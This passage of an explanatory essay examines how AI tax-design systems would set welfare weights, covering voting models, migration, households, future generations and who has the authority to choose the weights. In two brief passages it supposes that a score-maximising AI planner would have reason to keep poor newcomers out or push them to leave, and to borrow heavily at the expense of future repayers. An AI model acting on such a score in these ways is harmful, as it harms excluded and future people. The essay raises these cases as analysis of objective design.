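Roemer's own solution, in *The Democratic Political Economy of Progressive Income Taxation* (Roemer, 1999), is to divide each party into three factions. Opportunists want only to win, militants want to announce the policy that best suits the party's own voters, and reformists weigh both. A party changes its proposal only if all three factions agree. This blocks many of the moves that would keep a cycle going, so stable outcomes exist. In those outcomes, both the left and the right propose progressive taxes. In the working-paper version, Roemer (1998) doubts that this result would hold if high earners cut their work sharply in response to taxes. *The political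 economy of income taxation* (Roemer, 2007) allows almost any tax schedule and finds that the two parties may offer middle earners the same taxes and differ only in how they tax everyone else.

### Reforms that a majority would accept

Governments rarely choose a whole tax schedule at once. Bierbrauer, Boyer and Peichl (2021) ask in *Politically Feasible Reforms of Nonlinear Tax Systems* which changes to an existing schedule a majority would support. They study monotonic reforms, in which the change in a person's tax either never falls or never rises as income goes up. A majority supports such a reform if and only if the median earner gains from it.

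In the earlier example of a country of 1,000 people, raising the tax rate by one point between 60,000 and 61,000 dollars brought in a net 3,000 dollars, or 3 dollars per person, and the 400 people above that band each paid 10 dollars more. Now suppose that 800 people earn more than 21,000 dollars, that 30 earn between 20,000 and 21,000, and that the rate in this lower band is also 40 percent. Cutting that rate by one point saves each of the 800 people 10 dollars and costs the state 7,000 dollars, so everyone's grant falls by 7 dollars.

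| Reform | People who gain 3 dollars | People who lose 7 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the rate at 60,000 | 590 | 400 |
| Cut the rate at 20,000 | 800 | 170 |

Both reforms pass a vote. The cut takes money from the poorest 170 people, and a designer who values a dollar to them at more than about twice a dollar to the 800 would reject it. The increase at 60,000 passed the welfare test in the earlier example, where people above the band had an average weight of 0.5.

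Bierbrauer and Boyer prove that, from almost any Pareto-efficient tax schedule, a majority would support lowering rates below the median income and raising them above it. Rates below the median can fall until a further cut would make everyone worse off, and rates above it can rise until further increases would bring in no more revenue. If an AI tax designer installed the utilitarian schedule, a majority of selfish voters would therefore support moving it towards the median earner's preferred schedule, in which rates rise steeply around the middle. A designer with its own welfare weights could restrict itself to reforms that a majority supports and that also increase welfare under those weights.

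*Towards politically feasible and welfare-improving tax reforms* (2020), a summary of the three economists' work, reports that 78 percent of 394 tax reforms in 33 rich countries since 2000 were monotonic in this sense. In their simulations of past American reforms, the median earner gained in almost exactly the cases where a majority did. But the simulations show who would have gained money, not how anyone voted.

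American reforms followed the prediction only partly. Marginal rates fell for low earners, mainly through the Earned Income Tax Credit, and rates rose more steeply in the middle, but top rates came down. Bierbrauer and colleagues suggest that top rates may already have passed the point where they raised the most revenue. But with an *a* of 1.5, the federal top rate of 39.6 percent before the 2017 tax cut would have been past that point only if the elasticity was above 1, twice what Saez thought likely in the long run. Including state taxes lowers this elasticity threshold somewhat.

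### Who turns out

These models assume that everyone votes. In the flat-tax example, the winning rate falls from 50 to 25 percent if so many low earners don't vote that the middle voter makes 55,000 dollars.

In *Taxes and Turnout*, Bierbrauer, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2022) argue that the effect can go the other way, because parties choose their policies partly to influence who votes. In their model, two parties compete and people vote only if they have enough at stake. In equilibrium both parties propose the same policy, which maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility. Party competition therefore produces welfare weights without anyone choosing them.

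A group gets more weight if many of its members are likely to vote and are close to switching parties. The other part of the weight comes from turnout. A party wants its own supporters to care about winning, and wants its rival's supporters to feel that they may as well stay at home. In the working-paper version, Bierbrauer, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2021) write this part as

B / W₁ + (1 − B) / W₂,

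where B is the share of the group that supports party 1, and W₁ and W₂ measure how strongly each party's supporters are attached to it.

Suppose 80 percent of rich people and 20 percent of poor people support a pro-market party. If both parties' supporters are equally attached to their party, with W₁ and W₂ at 1, rich and poor get the same weight. If the pro-market party's supporters become twice as attached, the weight on the rich falls to 0.8 / 2 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the weight on the poor to 0.2 / 2 + 0.8 = 0.9. The poor now count 1.5 times as much as the rich, although the party most of them support has become weaker. The leading party has less need to excite its own voters, so it offers more redistribution to calm the other party's voters.

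Their example is Germany under Angela Merkel. Her Christian Democrats campaigned for market reforms in 2005 and almost lost. They then adopted many Social Democratic positions, and their lead over that party grew from 1 point to more than 10 in 2009, while turnout fell to post-war lows. The case fits the theory, but it could fit other theories too. The weights are a poor guide for an AI tax designer because they would change whenever one party's supporters became more enthusiastic, even if nobody's circumstances or views on fairness had changed.

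### Whether unequal democracies redistribute more

Meltzer and Richard's model predicts that more unequal democracies will have higher taxes and larger grants, a claim researchers can test. In the model, if top incomes rise until the mean is 67,500 dollars while the median stays at 45,000, the median earner's favourite flat rate rises from 50 to 57 percent.

Meltzer and Richard's theory predicts that more inequality leads voters to choose a larger government, but the evidence mostly doesn't support this. Roberto Perotti (1996) and Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini (2003) compared countries and found that more unequal ones had governments of the same size or smaller. Meltzer and Richard found evidence for their theory in American data in 1983, but *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* finds little support in a study of American states from 1979 to 1991. Luo (2021),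 in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, also finds that state data contradict the prediction, and attributes this partly to inequality that comes from capital rather than wages.

Meltzer and Richard also claim, without testing it, that taxes rose because countries gave poorer people the vote, which moved the decisive voter down the income scale. In a 2012 study of two centuries of inheritance taxes, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found little evidence that wider suffrage raised them, but strong evidence that mass mobilisation for war did. A 2015 review by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracies collect more tax than other countries, but found no reliable effect of democracy on inequality.

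There are several explanations for the weak record, and each one moves the result away from the median earner's current pay:

- **Expected mobility.** Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok showed in 2001 that a majority can rationally oppose redistribution if they expect to rise. A voter who earns 45,000 now but expects to average 55,000 wants a flat rate of 25 percent, if the rate will last. As the survey evidence showed, support for this idea is mixed.
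- **Other issues.** People choose parties for their positions on immigration, religion or race as well as taxes, so a voter who wants higher taxes may elect a government that cuts them.
- **Influence of the rich.** Bénabou found in 2000 that every form of political activity he had data on rises with income and education, which puts the decisive voter above the median. Rich people can also pay for campaigns.

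A ballot on a single tax removes the second explanation, since voters don't have to choose a party.

### Switzerland and California

On 30 November 2025, Swiss voters voted on a proposed 50 percent tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs to fund climate policy. Its supporters said it would affect 2,000 to 2,500 people, according to IMI Daily's *Swiss Voters Overwhelmingly Reject 50% Inheritance Tax*. A selfish median voter would have supported the tax, paying nothing and sharing in the benefits, but 78.3 percent of voters and every canton rejected it. Bloomberg's *Swiss Reject Millionaire Inheritance Tax Fearing Exodus of Rich* (2025) describes threats by wealthy entrepreneurs to leave the country. In 2015, 71 percent of voters had rejected a 20 percent tax on estates above 2 million francs, according to Baker McKenzie's *Swiss voters reject federal inheritance tax initiative*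 (2025).

Turnout in 2025 was 43 percent. About 34 percent of the electorate voted no and 9 percent voted yes.

California's vote in November 2026 was much closer. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of resident billionaires, mostly to fund healthcare. It lost by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax rejected on concern squeezing California's ultra-rich would harm the economy* (2026) reports that campaigns spent more than 400 million dollars on the proposition and two linked measures, over 90 percent of it against the tax. The tax won strong support in Los Angeles and San Francisco, where most of the state's billionaires live.

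Voters supported other taxes on the rich. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* reports that Californians extended a higher income tax on individual incomes above 371,000 dollars in the same election. Voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above a million dollars, and Colorado adopted graduated rates with a top rate of 8.4 percent. Campaign spending in those two states was far lower, and both measures taxed income instead of wealth, so we can't tell whether spending or the type of tax made the difference.

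### What a vote reveals

Voters could oppose Proposition 40 without being concerned for billionaires. Supporters expected the tax to raise 100 billion dollars. A Stanford study described by CBS News concluded that it might raise only about 30 billion, and that billionaires who had already left had taken about 30 percent of the state's billionaire wealth with them. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* estimated a net loss of 25 billion after counting the income tax lost from departing billionaires. A voter who gave billionaires' dollars no weight should have voted yes if she believed either of the first two figures and no if she believed the third. Much of the dispute was over the factual question of how many billionaires would leave, but voters could express their guesses about it only by voting yes or no on the tax.

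The ballot also offered only one version of the tax, at 5 percent. In June the union behind the measure had proposed 2 percent instead, but its talks with the governor failed, so nobody knows whether the lower rate would have won. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets unless another ballot measure repeals it, so a later vote on taxing wealth will be held under different rules.

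Even a vote on a full range of options reveals little about weights. Suppose the three groups that earn 20,000, 45,000 and 115,000 dollars vote on a flat tax, the elasticity is 0.25, and 50 percent wins. Each of these sets of welfare weights would make 50 percent the best rate:

| Weights | Earns 20,000 | Earns 45,000 | Earns 115,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the median earner | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Falling with income | 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
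| None on the median earner | 2.21 | 0 | 0.79 |

An AI tax designer that had only the election result could not tell these three sets of weights apart, even though they would lead to different decisions about who should pay for a new hospital or whether to cut the rate on low earnings. To distinguish them, it would need more votes, on taxes that treat the three groups differently, and the majorities in those votes might cycle.

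## Whose welfare is counted

Elections count only the people who vote, which leaves out children, most foreigners and everyone not yet born. An AI tax designer can also leave people out, because it adds up gains and losses over a list of people. Anyone who isn't on the list has a welfare weight of zero, however much the objective favours the poor. The programmer therefore has to decide who is on the list before choosing the weights.

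### Who is in the simulations

In their main experiments, Zheng et al. and Karten et al. each simulate at most 100 people. All of them are workers, and none are children.

One persona in *LLM Economist* is a 68-year-old retired school principal who lives on Social Security and a pension. But the simulation calculates everyone's income as earning power times hours worked, which leaves out pensions. If the principal stays retired, his income before tax is zero. The planner's score weights each person by one divided by that income, so his weight is undefined. The same is true for a carer or a student who earns nothing.

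A programmer could divide by some minimum income instead. With a minimum of one dollar, the principal's utility would count 20,000 times as much as that of the cleaner who earns 20,000 dollars. With a minimum of 1,000 dollars, it would count 20 times as much. If the programmer dropped him from the sum, it would not count. Equality times productivity needs no such choice because it gives the highest weight to whoever ranks last, even someone with no income.

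*LLM Economist* also counts only paid hours as effort, so its planner would treat a woman who spends 50 hours a week caring for her father as having plenty of free time. Zheng and colleagues warn that leaving out some communities or parts of the workforce could bias a system like theirs, but even a representative sample of workers would not include her.

### A newcomer who lowers the score

Suppose four people earn 5 coins each. Productivity, or total income, is 20 and equality is 1, so equality times productivity is 20. A fifth person moves in and earns 1 coin, twice what she earned at home, and nobody else loses anything. Total income rises to 21. Her income is 4 below each of the others', so the gaps add up to 16. Equality times productivity is now total income minus a quarter of those gaps, so it falls to 17.

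| Objective | Before, counting the four residents | After, counting all five | Before, counting all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 20 | 21 | 20.5 |
| Average income | 5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Lowest income (maximin) | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equality times productivity | 20 | 17 | 16 |

The move improves all four measures if the designer counts her from the start, but it raises only total income if she is added to the list when she arrives.

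The score falls because its rank weights always average 1. The newcomer gets a weight of 2, so the four residents' weights now add up to 3 instead of 4, and the residents, who have 5 coins each, together contribute 15 to the score instead of 20. When all the residents have the same income, a newcomer lowers this score if she earns less than half of that income. A planner that could influence who lives in the country would have a reason to keep such people out or make them leave.

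Total utility is harder to apply than total income. In the utility function that both simulations use, a person with one unit to spend has a utility of zero at any level of inequality aversion (η), leaving aside effort. The newcomer has one coin, so she adds nothing to total utility if the unit is a coin. With an η of 1, she adds 4.6 if the programmer counts in hundredths of a coin and subtracts 2.3 if he counts in tens of coins. The choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking of policies when the population is fixed. When the population can change, somebody has to decide how good a life must be before adding it counts as an improvement. Economists call this threshold the critical level.

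### People who can leave

Economists who study taxation and migration also have to choose whose welfare to count. Lehmann, Simula and Trannoy (2014), in *Tax Me If You Can! Optimal Nonlinear Income Tax between Competing Governments*, model two countries that compete for the same workers. Each government could count everyone born in the country, only the natives who still pay tax there, or all taxpayers including immigrants. They see no obvious way to choose, and agree with Mirrlees that an economist has no reason to favour one of these.

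The model uses maximin, which avoids the choice. People in it emigrate only if they are better off abroad, and the state must tax immigrants and natives alike. So, apart from the cost of moving, nobody on any of the three lists is worse off than the poorest native who stayed at home. A utilitarian still has to choose, because if the surgeon moves abroad, her gain counts on the first list but she drops out of the other two.

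Even a designer who gives no weight to rich people's welfare has to tax them less if they can leave. Mirrlees (1982), in *Migration and optimal income taxes*, treated incomes as fixed. According to Lehmann and colleagues, he found that the optimal tax divided by after-tax income equals one divided by the elasticity of migration. This elasticity is the percentage rise in the number of residents at a given skill level when their after-tax income rises by one percent.

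Suppose 1,000 people earn 100,000 dollars each, keep 60,000, and have a migration elasticity of 0.5. Taking another 600 dollars from each, one percent of what they keep, brings in 600,000 dollars. Five of them leave, which costs the state about 200,000 dollars in tax, so the increase is worth making. The gain and the loss are equal when people pay twice as much as they keep, an average rate of 67 percent.

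When people can also change how much they work, the maximin rate on top incomes becomes 1 / (1 + *a* × e + m), where e is the elasticity of income and m is the elasticity of migration. If *a* is 1.5 and e is 0.25, the rate is 72.7 percent when nobody can leave and 61.5 percent when m is 0.25, which Lehmann and colleagues use as an average for the top one percent. Foreigners move much more readily than natives. Among footballers in Europe, the elasticity of migration was about 1 for foreign players and 0.15 for players in their home country.

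The best tax schedule depends on how willingness to emigrate varies with income, as well as on its average. Lehmann and colleagues simulated three versions of the United States with the same average migration elasticity for the top one percent. In the version where willingness to leave rose fastest with income, the best tax bill fell as income rose above 2.9 million dollars, so the richest people paid less than people slightly below them. In the working-paper version, Lehmann, Simula and Trannoy (2013) report that the threat of emigration cuts the welfare of the worst-off by 0.4 to 5.3 percent and raises that of the top one percent by 19 to 29 percent, although the objective gives the top one percent no weight.

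Models differ on how much migration limits redistribution. Bierbrauer, Brett and Weymark (2013) study two governments competing for workers who can move freely, and find no equilibrium in which the least skilled receive a subsidy. In *Nonlinear Taxation and International Mobility in General Equilibrium* (2022), wages adjust when people move, and migration can then make marginal tax rates more progressive.

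A government could also keep taxing people who emigrate, as the United States does by taxing its citizens wherever they live. *Tax Policy in the Presence of Emigration* (Bhagwati and Hamada, 1982) analyses a proposal for an extra income tax on skilled people who leave poor countries, with the money going to developing countries. Supporters of the tax count the welfare of the people left behind, while an emigrant could object that she owes nothing to a state whose services she no longer uses.

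### People in other countries

Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002), in *Why World Redistribution Fails*, calculate what would happen if a tax designer counted the welfare of everyone in the world. They model 118 countries with about 93 percent of the world's people. If each country chooses the best flat tax and equal grant for its own residents, the Gini index of world consumption is 0.689, compared with 0.695 with no redistribution. A single world income tax would have a rate of 62 percent and pay everyone 3,112 dollars a year, more than the average income in 73 of the countries. It would reduce the Gini index to 0.25.

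People would work less than half as many hours, and the United States would send $16,432 per inhabitant abroad each year, compared with the $33 per inhabitant it gave in aid in 1998.

Kopczuk and colleagues then apply the inverse-optimum method to that aid. They ask how much the American government must value a foreigner's well-being, compared with an American's, for its aid to be the right amount:

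| Country | Implied weight on a resident's well-being |
|---|---|
| United States | 1 |
| France | 0.82 |
| Poland | 0.08 |
| India | 0.0035 |
| Ethiopia | 0.0005 |
| World average | 0.16 |

These weights apply to well-being, not dollars. In the model, a dollar does about 2,000 times as much good in Ethiopia as in the United States, so a government that valued an Ethiopian's well-being at even a hundredth of an American's would give more. The weights also depend on how strongly the objective favours worse-off people. India's is 0.0235 under the mildest version tested and 0.0001 under the strongest.

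A small aid budget may reflect a low weight on the recipients or a belief that aid gets stolen or wasted, and the calculation cannot separate the two. In 2002 the rock star Bono and Paul O'Neill, the American Treasury secretary, toured Africa together and argued about which explanation was right. Even if only 5 percent of aid reached Ethiopians, the implied weight on them would still be very low, at 0.01.

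People who would count only residents argue that residents obey the country's laws and pay for its services, and so have a claim on each other that outsiders lack. They can add that foreigners have their own governments. But the world calculation is evidence against relying on those governments, because the poorest people live in countries with few rich people to tax. Opponents also argue that nobody chooses where to be born, so a designer who corrects for parents' education, as Roemer would, should correct for country of birth too. A middle position, which gives foreigners a positive weight below 1, seems to me the easiest to defend, but it requires choosing that weight, and the implied weights are a poor source for it.

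### Households and the people inside them

Most tax data describe households, but the simulated workers live alone. Suppose a single person and a couple with two children each have 40,000 dollars to spend. With an η of 1, a designer who counts each household once weights an extra dollar equally whichever household receives it. A designer who counts each person weights the dollar four times as heavily if it goes to the family, because it benefits four people.

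Under maximin, the designer must also decide how much a family saves by sharing. If four people need four times as much as one, each member of a family of four with 40,000 dollars is as well off as a single person with 10,000. If they need only twice as much, a common assumption, each is as well off as a single person with 20,000. A single person with 15,000 dollars is therefore better off than the family members under the first assumption and worse off under the second.

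Both methods assume that the family shares its money equally. If a cleaner's husband earns 150,000 dollars and keeps it to himself, household data make her look rich. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found in 1997 that when Britain began paying child benefit to mothers, families spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's. So it matters who receives the money, even when the household's total is unchanged. Counting individuals allows for this, but a tax office rarely knows who spends what. A designer that looked only at individual incomes would treat a millionaire's spouse who had no income as destitute, even if the millionaire shared generously.

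Children raise a further problem. If they matter only because their parents care about them, a neglected child has almost no weight.

### Future people and public debt

The simulated governments return all their revenue every year, so they cannot borrow. If a programmer allowed borrowing and kept Zheng and colleagues' ten-year runs, the planner would have a strong incentive to borrow heavily near the end, because its score would leave out the people who repay the debt.

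Suppose a government borrows 1,000 dollars per person to fund a larger grant. At 3 percent annual interest, the repayment 35 years later is 2,814 dollars. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, the people who repay it will be twice as rich as those who received the grant. With an η of 1, their dollars count half as much, so the repayment counts as 1,407 dollars and the designer rejects the loan. If the designer also discounts the welfare of future people by 1.5 percent a year, the repayment counts as only 835 dollars, and the designer approves the loan.

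The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called this second reduction "ethically indefensible" in 1928, since a person's date of birth doesn't change how much a loss hurts. Others reply that people care more about their own generation and their children than about distant descendants. They also argue that without any reduction, a small permanent gain for countless future people could justify almost any sacrifice today. A small reduction to account for the chance that humanity dies out is less controversial.

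Taxes and child benefits also affect how many people are born, so the newcomer problem arises here too. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that a designer who maximises total utility could prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one with excellent lives. He called this the repugnant conclusion. Maximising average utility avoids it, but adding a miserable person would then count as an improvement if the others were even more miserable. The designer can avoid both results by counting a new life as a gain only if its utility is above a critical level greater than zero, but then the birth of someone whose life is good but below that level counts as a loss.

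### Spite and prejudice

A designer can count a person's welfare but exclude some of her preferences, such as envy. Suppose three neighbours envy a surgeon so much that each of them values every dollar she loses at 40 cents. Destroying $1,000 of her money would then cost her $1,000 and benefit them by $1,200 in total. A designer who weights all four people equally and counts envy would approve of destroying the money.

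Harsanyi, who proved the theorem about weighted sums of utility, argued in 1977 that a utilitarian should exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person doesn't require helping him to hurt another. Two centuries earlier, Jeremy Bentham had held that even a cruel man's pleasure is good in itself, though the harm he does usually outweighs it. On Bentham's view, the designer should count the neighbours' envy but look for a less harmful way to relieve it.

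Excluding envy can violate the Pareto principle. If two neighbours resent each other so much that each would prefer that they both lose 1,000 dollars, a designer who ignores their resentment will reject a change that both want. Harsanyi's defenders can accept this, since they doubt that a state should serve such wishes even when everyone shares them.

In 1977, Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any preference about what other people receive, kind or hostile, because doing so lets some people count more than once. A popular man would count for more because of his friends' wishes, and a member of a despised minority would count for less because of her neighbours' prejudice. In *LLM Economist*, his rule would exclude the teacher persona's satisfaction when the wealthy pay more, but not the retail clerk's wish to keep more of her own pay.

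The teacher might answer that her view is a judgment about justice, not a taste. Many people who resent high incomes believe the rich gained them unfairly. A designer that sees only choices or votes cannot tell these motives apart. Someone may oppose a benefit for immigrants because she dislikes them or because she expects it to cost too much, and she would vote the same way either way.

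## Who may set the weights

An economist can estimate how much a reform gives a cleaner and takes from a surgeon. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that economics offers no way to tell whether the gain is larger than the loss, because people's choices provide no common scale for comparing their satisfaction. He accepted that people make such comparisons every day, but thought they rest on a convention of treating people as alike, which is an ethical idea and not a finding. In 1938 he retold a story about a British official who explained to a Brahmin that everyone's happiness counts equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with him, but knew of no scientific way to settle the question.

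The same objection came up in 2023, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal regulation, proposed official welfare weights. In its reply to critics, OMB (2023) quoted Harsanyi's point that comparisons between people can be mistaken without being meaningless. It also cited the economist Daniel Acland, who argued that weights only require comparing groups. In his view, it is enough if rich and poor people would, on average, benefit similarly from the same income, and anyone who denies this should provide evidence. That is a good answer to the Brahmin, but it is an argument about who bears the burden of proof, so it doesn't refute Robbins, who never denied that we may choose to treat people as alike.

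Adding up dollars without weights is still a value judgment, because it gives everyone's dollar a weight of 1.

### Three tests

Political philosophers distinguish a good rule from a rule that someone has the right to impose. A stranger who wrote an excellent tax code could not send anyone a bill. Accounts of what gives a government that right differ, but three requirements come up repeatedly:

- The people who must obey have authorised whoever decides. John Locke wrote in 1689 that a government may not tax people without the consent of the majority, given directly or through representatives.
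- They can examine the reasons. John Rawls held that citizens who use political power over each other owe each other reasons that people with different religions and philosophies could accept.
- They can hold the decision makers to account and change the decision. Philip Pettit argues that people are free under a government only if they can contest what it does.

Some philosophers, such as Richard Arneson, think instead that whoever produces the best results should decide. This is hard to apply to welfare weights, because we need weights to judge which results are best.

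| Who chooses | Authorised by the people who must obey? | Can people examine the reasons? | Can people change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | No | Only if the developers publish the objective | Only if their government can drop the system |
| Expert economists | Only through the government that appoints them | Usually | Through the same government |
| Legislature | Yes, by election | Partly, since members debate rates and not weights | Yes, at the next election |
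| Citizens' assembly | Only if a parliament or a referendum gives it the task | Yes, if it publishes them | Not directly, since its members go home |
| Direct vote | Yes | No, a ballot records no reasons | Yes, by voting again |
| Survey | No | Partly, if researchers ask for them | No |

### Weights that governments have published

Two governments have published welfare weights for their officials. Both used the same formula:

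weight = (national median income / the group's median income)^ε.

The exponent ε plays the same role as inequality aversion (η). Britain uses 1.3 and the United States used 1.4. The last column shows the weights at 0.34, the average in Capozza and Srinivasan's experiment with American participants.

| Group's income | Britain, 1.3 | United States, 1.4 | Experiment, 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 2.46 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
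| The median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Four times the median | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

The British figure comes from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the manual officials use to compare options for public projects and regulations. It describes 1.3 as an estimate from a review of international evidence. Officials may apply the weights after adjusting incomes for household size, but they must show the weighted results beside the unweighted ones. Ministers and other decision makers then balance the considerations themselves.

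The Treasury has used different numbers for different purposes. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers future costs and benefits, lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and adopts 1.0. Under the two documents, a pound for someone twice as rich is worth 41 pence if that person is alive today and 50 pence if they belong to a richer future generation. There may be a reason for the difference, but it doesn't come from the evidence on how much a pound matters to a richer person.

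The United States set its number more publicly. OMB published a draft of Circular A-4, its guidance on judging regulations, in April 2023. The draft received 4,498 comments, and an outside contractor chose nine experts to review it. OMB started from 1,711 estimates collected by Acland and David Greenberg. These came from studies of how people take risks, how they spread their spending over time, and how satisfied they say they are. OMB removed duplicates and added evidence on how much more people pay for safety as their incomes rise.

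OMB also dropped a survey of experts and estimates inferred from income taxes, because both could reflect views about what ought to be. The tax estimates assume that governments want everyone to sacrifice the same amount of utility. The remaining 1,636 estimates from 158 studies gave an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.37, which OMB rounded to 1.4. Other choices of evidence gave figures up to 1.8, which would cut the weight of a household on twice the median income from 0.38 to 0.29.

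OMB called its estimate descriptive because it measures how fast the value of money falls as a person's income rises, not how much priority poor people deserve. But it added that any such measure becomes a value judgment when a policy decision relies on it. Most of the evidence concerns how people manage their own money, so using it to compare different people requires the convention Robbins described.

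*Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* objects that OMB's weights heavily penalise households above the median and make protection against property damage inefficient. Suppose a flood rule costs median households 400 dollars and prevents 1,000 dollars of damage to households with twice the median income. The weighted benefit is 379 dollars, less than the cost, so the rule fails, although the richer households could have paid the whole cost and still gained 600 dollars. In *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist, one of the nine reviewers, would keep ordinary market values in the main estimate and show the effects on each group separately, so that decision makers can weigh the two. This resembles the menu of policies on a Pareto frontier.

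OMB issued the final circular in November 2023. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed a deregulation order directing OMB to revoke the circular and restore the 2003 version. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley 2025) dates the withdrawal to February 2025. The order contained no new estimate of how much a dollar matters to a richer person. Agencies went back to adding up dollars without the 1.4 elasticity.

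The withdrawal can count as accountability, because voters had elected a president with the power to remove the weights. But probably few of those voters had heard of the 1.4, so the election is weak evidence of whether they wanted it.

Nobody designed either number for setting income taxes. Assume an *a* of 1.5, an elasticity of 0.25, and top earners who have 20 times as much to spend as a person whose weight is 1. If an AI tax designer then used 1.4, the best top rate would be about 72 percent. An official who approved 1.4 for judging flood rules did not approve that tax rate. A government that wants to reuse a published weight for taxes should ask for new approval.

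### Experts and developers

The best argument for letting economists choose the weights is that they know what a number such as an η of 3 implies, and many citizens don't. Economists can also keep the weights steady between elections and write down their reasons. The public can learn more about OMB's choice from its written answers to thousands of comments than voters can learn about their own choices from most tax debates.

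The standard reply to the view that experts should set the weights comes from the philosopher David Estlund, who argued in 2008 that knowing better than others doesn't give someone the right to rule them. His reply is especially strong here because economists are experts on how a weight affects taxes, not on how much a poor person's gain should matter. Experts appointed by an elected government avoid part of the objection, since voters can remove the people who appointed them.

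Developers have a practical claim to set the weights. Someone has to enter the first values, and the people who build a system know which scores can be misleading, such as the one in *LLM Economist* that can rise when everyone becomes poorer. If they publish their code, anyone can rerun it with other weights. Zheng and colleagues released theirs and asked two outsiders, a law dean and an AI specialist at the World Economic Forum, to review the ethical risks before publication.

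But taxpayers had authorized neither the reviewers nor the company, and a company selling such a system might keep its objective secret. It might also sell the same default η to several governments, so that one programmer's choice would shape taxes in countries with different views. Learning the objective from people doesn't remove the developer's influence. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that researchers still decide whose preferences to sample and how to combine them.

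### Legislatures

An elected parliament has the strongest claim to set the weights, and in many countries the law already gives it the power to tax. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids the Crown to raise money without Parliament's consent. Members of a parliament can hear evidence on a proposal and amend it, and voters can remove them over it.

The main difficulty is that parliaments agree on tax rates, not on weights. Suppose one party gives top earners a weight of 0.625 and believes the elasticity is 0.25, while another gives them a weight of 0.25 and believes it is 0.5. With an *a* of 1.5, both parties want a top rate of 50 percent and can pass it together. If an AI tax designer required them to agree on a weight first, they would disagree and might pass no law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended agreements in which people accept the same result for different reasons.

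Parliaments may also listen to some groups more than others. The weights implied by present taxes can reflect lobbying, and those implied by Dutch taxes favour the middle class. A parliament that voted openly on weights would at least have to defend such a preference in public. It could also adopt a range of weights instead of a single value, and make the range expire after each election.

### Assemblies, ballots and surveys

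A citizens' assembly draws ordinary people by lot, gives them time to question experts, and asks them for a recommendation. Its members could spend several weekends learning how an η of 1 would affect a cleaner's taxes, and they would not have to think about re-election. But the public would not have elected them. With 150 members, chance alone can shift the share on one side by about 8 percentage points, so a second assembly might reach the opposite majority.

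In 2020 a French assembly of 150 people made 149 proposals on climate policy, including a 4 percent levy on large dividend payments. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on without a filter, but he rejected three, including the levy, and the members could not overrule him. Ireland used a better arrangement when it considered abortion. An assembly recommended a change, and about two thirds of voters approved it in a referendum in 2018. An assembly could similarly prepare two or three sets of weights for a public vote.

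*Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes using language models to find collective answers to open-ended questions. It notes that voting usually requires a short list of options fixed in advance, while deliberation doesn't work for millions of people and offers no guarantees about its outcome. Using language models could let people say that disability or unpaid care should affect the weights, even if neither was on a ballot, but the model's wording would influence what they end up supporting.

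The economist Robin Hanson proposed that people vote on values and leave the choice of policies to betting markets. *Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the vote but replaces the markets with an AI planner. In each round, people vote on an objective from a preset list, which might include total utility, the product of everyone's utilities, and the utility of the worst-off person. The planner designs rules to raise the chosen objective, people work and trade under those rules, and they vote again. In Koster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people voted on rules they had already played under.

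Repeated voting lets people correct a choice after living with it. But whoever writes the list of objectives still has great influence, since a libertarian would find nothing to vote for among those three. The mathematical framework also lets the planner's own preferences enter the vote. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these could express moral principles, though they could equally express a government's wish for revenue. Any method of combining the votes is also subject to the limits that Arrow and others proved.

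Their example is a game in which players pick apples and pay tax on them. The planner's score is

s × (all apples picked) + (1 − s) × (apples picked by the player with the fewest).

With s at 0.5, an apple picked by the poorest player counts twice as much as an apple picked by anyone else. The program sets s without a vote, by giving each player a random degree of selfishness between 0 and 1 and taking the average. The formula counts apples before tax, so giving the poorest player some of the others' apples raises the score only if it changes how much people pick. Voters who wanted more equality after tax would not get what they asked for. Zhang and colleagues report no results from the game, which they offer as part of a research agenda.

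A survey gives less authority than a vote, even if its sample is more representative. The British adults who answered Layard and Oparina's questions did not know that their answers might set anyone's taxes, and nobody had asked them to decide for the country. A parliament can use such answers as evidence, as it uses other opinion polls.

### What governments have asked AI to do

Governments began using AI to work on the text of laws in 2025. In April, the United Arab Emirates, which has no personal income tax, announced that AI would help draft legislation and suggest amendments to existing laws. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that the US Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to find federal regulations that agencies could delete because no statute requires them. According to an internal presentation, the tool had handled 1,083 sections of regulation at the housing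 department, which runs rent subsidies for poor households. Staff could review its suggestions, and one employee said that it had misread the law in places.

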